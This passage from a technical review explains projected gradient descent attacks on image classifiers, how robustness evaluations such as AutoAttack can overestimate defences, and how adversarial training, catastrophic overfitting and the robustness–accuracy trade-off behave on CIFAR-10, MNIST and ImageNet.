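| Gain in loss, 3δ₁ − δ₂ | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| ρ × dual norm of (3, −1) | 0.1 × 4 | 0.1 × √10 | 0.1 × 3 |

In each column, the first step stays inside the ball, the second overshoots by 0.02 in the relevant norm, and the projection brings δ back to the boundary. The gain equals ρ times the dual norm of the gradient, the most any perturbation in the ball could achieve here. A norm between L2 and L∞ gives an intermediate result. With p = 4, the formula of Mehouachi and Jabari gives (0.095, −0.066) and a gain of 0.351.

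A single step of size 0.1 would have reached the same three points, because the gradient never changed. PGD is worth the extra computation only when the gradient changes. Suppose that lowering the second value raises the loss only until δ₂ = −0.05, and that lowering it further reduces the loss at the same rate. Under L∞, the best possible gain is then 0.35, at (0.1, −0.05). FGSM takes one step of 0.1 to (0.1, −0.1) and gains 0.3, because the second value overshoots the peak and its contribution falls back to zero. PGD with steps of 0.02 recomputes the gradient at each step, so the second value reverses direction after passing −0.05. The first value reaches 0.1 in five steps, the second ends up alternating between −0.04 and −0.06, and the gain settles at 0.34.

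### Why L1 needs special care

Pixel limits barely affect the L∞ and L2 attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, but they strongly affect the L1 attack. An L1 ball of radius 12 lets a single value change by 12, twelve times the full range from black to white, so much of the ball consists of points with invalid pixel values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, identify this as a key reason earlier L1 versions of PGD were weaker than other L1 attacks.

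Projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping the pixels can leave part of the budget unused. Take an image with two values, 0.8 and 0.1, a radius of 1 and a δ of (1, 1). The L1 projection gives (0.5, 0.5). The first pixel can rise by only 0.2, so clipping leaves (0.2, 0.5), which uses 0.7 of the budget. The closest point that satisfies both limits is (0.2, 0.8), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage version never ends up further from the original image than the exact projection, and often ends up closer, so the attack can't reach some permitted perturbations. Their exact projection takes essentially the same time as the ordinary L1 projection. In tests on two CIFAR-10 models, it strengthened almost every L1 attack they tried, including those by Maini and colleagues and by Tramèr and Boneh.

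In L∞ attacks, the ball and the pixel range both limit each value separately, so clipping each value gives the exact projection onto their overlap, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out.

Changing only one value per step also causes two problems. First, 50 steps can change at most 50 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Second, the attack can get stuck. If the largest gradient entry is for a pixel that is already white and the step brightens it, clipping undoes the change, and the next step may well repeat it. CleverHans does not allow its standard PGD to run under L1 because of the first problem, and directs the user to a separate attack. Maini and colleagues avoid the second problem by considering only pixels that the step can still change.

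Croce and Hein show that, once the pixel limits are taken into account, the steepest step that uses the whole budget changes several values rather than one. It pushes the value with the largest gradient entry to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. In a random image, a value has room to change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values, and the calculated average is slightly higher. This partly justifies earlier attacks that changed several values at a time for speed. Tramèr and Boneh changed a fixed number, while Maini and colleagues drew a random number between 5 and 20 at each step and split α equally among the chosen values. Croce and Hein's own attack starts with a fifth of all values and narrows the selection as it goes. Training with it produced a model that resisted L1 attacks at radius 12, where training with standard L1 PGD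 had failed.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack and notes that the step size α is usually smaller than the radius ρ. The ratio αK/ρ is more informative because it gives the total distance the attack can move in K steps, measured in radii. Two points in the ball can be up to 2ρ apart, so an attack with a random start needs αK of at least 2ρ to guarantee that it can reach any part of the boundary.

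To test their models at many radii ρ, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5ρ/100. For K steps, the general rule is a step size of α = 2.5ρ/K. This lets the attack cross the whole ball and have half a radius of movement left to explore the boundary. At a radius of 8/255 with 100 steps, α is 0.2/255.

For training on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2/255 at the same radius of 8/255, for a total of 14/255. With a random start, one value in four begins within 2/255 of one end of its interval and cannot reach the other end. This matters little, because the attack rarely needs every value at its limit. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3, for a total of 0.4, which is even shorter relative to the radius (1.33 radii). This total is enough for most MNIST pixels, because they are pure black or pure white and can move in only one direction, which makes their interval 0.3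 wide.

| Setting | ρ | α | K | Runs | αK/ρ | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, L∞ | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest CIFAR-10 test, L∞ | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training, L∞ | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST test, L∞ | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
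| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test, L2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 |

A step can also be too long. In the two-value example with the peak at −0.05, steps of 0.06 make the second value jump between 0 and −0.06, and the gain alternates between 0.3 and 0.34. The last point may then be worse than an earlier one, so some versions, including Croce and Hein's, return the best point of the run. The 2025 paper on the momentum-based matrix notes that sign steps need not converge even on convex problems, where the textbook method does with a suitable step size. In the extreme case, an L∞ step of 2ρ or more lands on the corner ρ·sign(g) wherever it starts, so it keeps nothing of the previous position.

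Replacing δ completely at each step, instead of changing it gradually, is sometimes harmless. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) compared the two methods on networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, replacement reached a high loss within a few steps. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids more fully, gradual steps ended with a much higher loss than replacement. The paper's explanation is that the region of high loss is broad in the first case and narrow in the second. Nobody knows in advance which case applies to a given model, so it is sensible to try more than one step size.

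### What the search costs

Each step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. R runs of K steps therefore take RK passes of each kind, plus one forward pass per run to get the model's final answer. FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass. The projection adds little computation, since even the L1 version only sorts the pixel values.

During training, each attack step adds a forward and backward pass to the one that updates the weights, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues run the attack only once per image. They saw no benefit in restarting within a batch because the same image comes up again in later passes through the data, each time with a new random start.

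In testing, extra computation keeps finding more errors, but at a falling rate. These are the results of Mądry and colleagues for their MNIST model at a radius of 0.3:

| Attack | Forward–backward pairs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

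Increasing the number of forward and backward pass pairs from 40 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered it from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings did not lower it significantly further. Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both radii tested. Maini and colleagues report that up to ten restarts of all their attacks, some of which do not use gradients, cut accuracy by 5 to 10% across their models. They tested only the first 1,000 images, but at 5,000 pairs per image, the L2 attack alone still took five million pairs for each model.

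## What it means when the search finds nothing

A perturbation that PGD finds proves that the model has a weakness, and anyone can check it with one forward pass. A search that finds nothing shows, by itself, only that one attack, with one loss, step size and number of runs, failed on that image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. For the same reason, a model in which PGD finds no backdoor may still have one.

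True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. PGD tries only some of these perturbations, so its estimate can be too high but not too low. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) notes that checking them all is generally intractable. Stopping a search early can make a model look much more robust than it is. In an example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), an attack made an adversarially trained MNIST model classify a 0 as a 5. The smallest perturbation it had found had an L2 norm of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000.

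### Evidence that PGD searches well

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They first ran it 20 times on the same image from random points in the L∞ ball. The loss rose similarly each time and soon levelled off. They then ran it 100,000 times on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. For every image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

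The PGD runs ended at different points, typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is an L2 distance of about 1.4. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD was reaching many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, so it mattered little which one a run reached.

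Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a model that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. They compare this with cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with limited computing power.

Isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist even when the search doesn't find them. If 0.003% of random starts led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. But the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and the starts that lead to a damaging perturbation could be far rarer than 0.003%.

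*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that if the network is wide enough and the L2 radius and steps are small, PGD very probably ends close to a local maximum on the boundary of the ball, though not necessarily the highest one.

A smooth, level loss curve is not evidence of robustness. Durgule recorded the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss curves and the alignment of successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the models better.

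### The MNIST model that PGD overrated

The conjecture covers only first-order attacks, and other attacks can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. For the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained under L∞, PGD could not find any even at an L2 radius of 4.5, which is large enough to change the true digit. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, found them at much smaller radii. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave it misclassified.

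Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the released model at an L2 radius of 1.5. Its accuracy was 88% under an iterative gradient attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack. The median perturbation size needed to fool the model was 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, compared with more than 5 in the original PGD results.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first-layer threshold mentioned earlier. The layer's main filters output zero for any pixel value below about 0.3, and most MNIST pixels are black. An L∞ attack at radius 0.3 cannot push a black pixel over the threshold, so it works on a smooth part of the loss. An L2 attack can push some pixels over, but the filters' output stays flat until a pixel crosses the threshold. Their gradient at a black pixel is therefore zero, which gives PGD no information about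 which pixels to choose.

They trained their own MNIST models and attacked them at an L2 radius of 2. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and the last column also includes a second gradient-based attack.

| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 only | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| "Avg", three norms | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
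| "Max", three norms | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

The L∞-trained model is by far the worst of the four, although it looks like the best when judged by PGD alone. The models in the last two rows also look more robust under PGD than they are, even though their training included L2 attacks. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the attack finds, which it can do either by making the model more robust or by making the attack fail.

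### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are missing or useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. In the MNIST model it arose accidentally during training. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes it, and called the effect "obfuscated gradients". They found three causes and a way to get around each.

| Cause | Where it arises | How the attacker gets round it |
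|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect gradients | A step that cleans the image and has no usable derivative | Run the step normally in the forward pass, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass |
| Random gradients | A random transformation of the image before classification | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long computation, such as an optimisation loop run on each image | Rewrite the search in terms of another variable, so that gradients need not pass through the loop |

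Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a formal guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defence was tested without any adversarial training it had been combined with. They broke the seventh only partly, leaving 55% accuracy. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it did not obfuscate gradients.

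They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.

A model that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, paying particular attention to defences that add random noise inside the network.

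The problem has continued. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. It also cites work showing that flawed gradients and single trials inflated the measured robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of its settings, even when no defence was designed to mislead it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

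Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that starts with a step size of 2ρ and reduces it as the search goes on. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after about 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if both the best loss has not improved since then and the last check left the step size unchanged. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction abruptly. The user sets only the number of steps.

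PGD can fail because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the model's scores. Suppose a model has two classes and the correct one leads by 2. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no decision, but it raises the lead to 200. The other class's probability is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

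They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on scale:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. If the first class is correct, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

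Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD left average robust accuracy at 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are Auto-PGD, run once on cross-entropy and once on a targeted form of DLR. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the percentage of images that four CIFAR-10 models classify correctly at a radius of about 8/255. One model is by Mądry and colleagues, and the other three are from later papers by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their co-authors.

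| Model | Clean | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The Atzmon model is the one with vanishing gradients. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the gradient-free attack cut accuracy to 20.4%. Anyone who had run only the wrong attack would have concluded that either model was highly robust.

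AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models.

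Auto-PGD also misses adversarial examples. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where it failed to move a CIFAR-10 image into class 7. Its loss pushed down only the highest-scoring class other than 7, so classes 8 and 9 kept alternating as the highest-scoring class. Using a loss that pushes down every class scoring above the target found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model. Replacing projection with a penalty for leaving the ball found a further 0.3% to 1.3%.

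### Stopping when PGD repeats itself

PGD with a fixed step size is still a common test, often with 1,000 steps per image. Doldo and colleagues noticed that under L∞, many of those steps repeat a cycle. If an attack without momentum returns to an earlier δ, it must repeat the same path forever, as in the two-value example above. Their version of PGD stores a hash of each δ and stops when one recurs. It also stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, which takes only two or three steps in most successful attacks.

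In tests on twelve RobustBench models with a limit of 1,000 steps, stopping a search when it repeated a point left robust accuracy unchanged. This saved between 42% and 96% of the steps on ten models. On the other two, both CIFAR-100 models, it saved less than 2% because most searches did not repeat a point within the limit.

Once a cycle is detected, more steps from the same start are useless, but another start or another attack might still succeed. When Doldo and colleagues used the saved steps for random restarts on seven CIFAR models, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. This fits the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found. But robust accuracy under plain PGD differed from RobustBench's figures by up to about 7 points on CIFAR-100, so a different attack can find errors that restarts miss.

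Doldo and colleagues also report that PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but this comparison looks unreliable. For one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, whereas Croce and Hein had lowered the same model's accuracy to 61.74% with a single run of 100 steps.

### Certified bounds

Certification proves that no perturbation in the ball can change the model's answer on a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may be either robust or vulnerable. An attack gives an upper bound. Some certification methods solve a slow optimisation problem for each image, while others give guarantees that hold with high probability. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* instead builds networks whose scores change by no more than the input does, measured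 in L2. If the top score leads by g, no perturbation with an L2 norm below g/√2 can change the label. For one MNIST model at an L∞ radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The bounds are rarely this close. In 2020, certified defences were still well behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

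## Projected gradient descent inside adversarial training

Adversarial training uses PGD to perturb the training images and trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation selects the perturbation that raises the loss most on each image, and the outer minimisation selects the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ = 0. If the worst-case loss is close to zero on every image, no perturbation in the ball can make the model misclassify any of them. The formula takes the training data as given, including any images that an attacker has poisoned.

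Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training alternates between approximate solutions:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image, using the current weights, to find its δ.
3. Treat every δ as a constant, and compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient.
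5. Take the next batch and search again, because the weights have changed.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 leaves something out. The search for δ used the weights, so different weights would have produced a different δ, and a full derivative would have to run back through every PGD step. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which step 3 is exact anyway. Let f(θ) be the largest loss in the ball for one image, and let δ* be the perturbation that reaches it. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and δ* is the only maximiser, then

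∇f(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held constant

This works because δ* is already the best choice. A small change in θ may shift the best δ slightly, but near a maximum such a shift hardly changes the loss. (A later method for removing backdoors instead uses an implicit gradient, which accounts for the shift.)

For a model with one weight θ > 0 and the loss θδ, where |δ| ≤ ρ, the worst perturbation is δ = ρ, so the worst-case loss is f(θ) = ρθ. Its slope is ρ, the same as the slope of θδ with δ held at ρ. If θ = 1, ρ = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update in step 4 lowers θ to 0.9, and the worst-case loss falls from 1 to 0.9.

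### Conditions that deep networks do not meet

The theorem assumes the true maximiser, but PGD may return a point with lower loss. Suppose the search in this example stops early, at δ = −ρ/2. The slope of θδ with respect to θ is then −0.5, and the update raises θ from 1 to 1.05. The loss at the chosen δ falls slightly, from −0.5 to −0.525, but the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.05. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem does not strictly apply.

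Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst-case loss within that region. This reply is correct but weak. In the example, −ρ/2 is the worst perturbation between −ρ and −ρ/2, and the update lowers the loss there but raises it at ρ.

There may also be more than one maximiser. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher uses the same loss with ρ = 1 and θ = 0. Every δ then gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, so the update pushes θ below 0. This increases the worst-case loss, |θ|, however small the learning rate is.

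This contradicts a corollary in Mądry and colleagues' paper that moving against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss unless that gradient is zero. They prove that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and infer that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at θ = 0 it rises in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published the correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). When there are several maximisers, the slope of f in any direction is the largest of their individual slopes, so a safe update has to lower the loss at all of them.

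Exact ties may be rare, but PGD reaches many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and near-ties can keep training from converging when the update has a fixed size. If θ = 0.01 in the example, the worst δ is 1 and the update moves θ to −0.09. The worst δ is then −1, so the next update moves θ back to 0.01, and the cycle repeats forever. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that a related procedure, in which attacker and model take turns giving their best response, may also fail to converge for a linear classifier. The game they study nevertheless has a unique equilibrium, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

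The remaining condition, a continuous gradient, matters less. Common components such as ReLU units make the gradient discontinuous at certain points, but Mądry and colleagues argue that these points are so few that training should never encounter one.

In practice, their loss on perturbed training images fell steadily. Latorre and colleagues propose a different update, Danskin's Descent Direction, which raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

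The new update also did poorly in a test on film reviews. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that a text classifier trained with it kept 39% to 67% accuracy under four attacks. Dividing the model's scores by a suitable constant during the search made the attacks much stronger, and accuracy fell to between 18% and 32%. A model with no adversarial training scored 19% to 32% on the same test. A PGD-trained text model lost most of its apparent robustness in the same way.

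### The original results on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of two sizes, simple and wide, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The wide network's layers were ten times as wide. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
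| Simple | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The last row was a strong result in 2017, although better models have long since passed it.

FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD. Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests they had learned to recognise the attack. FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that a network can infer the label from the perturbation itself. At smaller radii, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds much the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

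### Why capacity matters

A robust classifier has to put the whole ball around each training image on the correct side of a boundary, whereas an ordinary one only has to put the image itself there, so the robust classifier may need a much more complicated boundary. In the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, very small networks that learned the digits well under standard training predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD.

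On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. Widening also reduced the average loss on the perturbed training images from 1.11 to 0.02. The wide network had therefore fitted almost all of those images, but it failed to generalise and still misclassified more than half of the perturbed test images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

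FGSM training takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training and a quarter as much as seven-step PGD training, so one-step training remains attractive despite the zeros in the table. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, interest in it revived when Wong and colleagues added random noise before the FGSM step, though the noise helps less at larger radii.

The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a case on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the training data).

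Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to see what happened within the epoch. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.82 to 0, so the FGSM perturbations used in training were no longer close to a damaging direction. The model was in effect training on clean images, which would explain the better clean accuracy.

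A weak test would not have detected the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, partly because three steps of 2/255 add up to less than the perturbation radius. Images the model had classified by a small margin tended to fail first.

Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust region.

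Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops too far. The reset needs a training method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where it scored slightly above a multi-step method that needs about twice as much computation. Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, where Pan argues that the average drifts too.

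### An explanation through Lp norms

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) started from the observation that one-step training collapses under L∞ but not under L2. Their comparison used an L2 radius of 32/255, or about 0.125. The L∞ ball at 8/255 contains perturbations with an L2 norm almost 14 times as large, so the difference may come from the size of the ball as much as from its shape.

They blame concentrated gradients, in which a few pixel values account for most of the gradient g. Their measure of concentration is a participation ratio:

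PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ equals n, the number of pixel values, if all entries of the gradient have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/n). On CIFAR-10, a PR₁ of 12 would give a cosine of about 0.06, so the FGSM step would be almost perpendicular to the gradient. PR₁ fell sharply just as the models collapsed.

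Training with a lower p keeps the step closer to the gradient, but no fixed p worked well everywhere. Values of 2 or 4 prevented collapse, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. CIFAR-10 models did not collapse at p of about 16 to 32, while CIFAR-100 models collapsed at 16 and above.

Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image. They set a minimum cosine τ between the step and the gradient, and solve an approximate formula for q, which is related to p by 1/p + 1/q = 1:

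q = 1 + (τ√(n/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH

ΔH, the entropy gap, is the plain average of −log(share) minus the average weighted by the shares, where each share is |gᵢ| divided by the sum of all the |gᵢ|. For example, if τ is 0.72 and ΔH is 0.5, p is about 28 when √(PR₁/n) is 0.707, and drops to 3.5 when the gradient becomes more concentrated and √(PR₁/n) falls to 0.6.

The method adds only 2% overhead to FGSM training. On ImageNet at a radius of 6/255, it kept 19.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 0.08% for FGSM training and 17.1% for the better of two methods that add noise. It did not collapse in 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, though robustness declined gradually late in training. These results fit the explanation but do not establish it, because a lower p also shrinks the ball, which itself makes collapse less likely.

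### Current robustness and its cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between robust models and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel could find them, followed by the results of the most robust model in each category.

| Dataset and budget | Average change in clean accuracy, points | Best model: clean | Best model: AutoAttack |
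|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | −7.9 (41 models) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −4.0 (9 models) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | −14.0 (10 models) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | −8.5 (30 models) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A very large network by Amini and colleagues has the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, 75.28% as measured with AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, which modifies the features of a trained model. The model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% on the same test. The newest entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so a better model may exist outside the leaderboard.

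The model's true robust accuracy may also be lower. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to design attacks for individual models, particularly where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness.

The best CIFAR-10 model at this radius is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. The wide network by Mądry and colleagues scored 7.9 points lower than it did with standard training, the same as the average loss in the table.

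### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that finds the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. The setting that Tramèr and Boneh used to study conflicts between norms shows how this can happen. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and the weak features are individually noisy but their average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. A standard model will use the average, but a small L∞ perturbation can reverse it. A robust model therefore has to rely mainly on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to about 95%.

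It is much less clear whether real images behave like the toy setting, where the balls around inputs with different labels overlap, so no classifier can be right about all of them. If a person can still name the object in every image within the ball, the balls of different classes do not overlap, and a fully accurate and robust classifier exists in principle. This condition seems likely to hold for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Finding such a classifier may still take more data or a better training method than anyone has.

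Several groups blame the training method. Xue, Wang and colleagues, in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that the usual weighted average of clean and adversarial loss does not give the best trade-off. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to using one loss for both attacker and model. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate. Training the model to lower this bound limits its errors, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing any, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy may be weaker than it looks.

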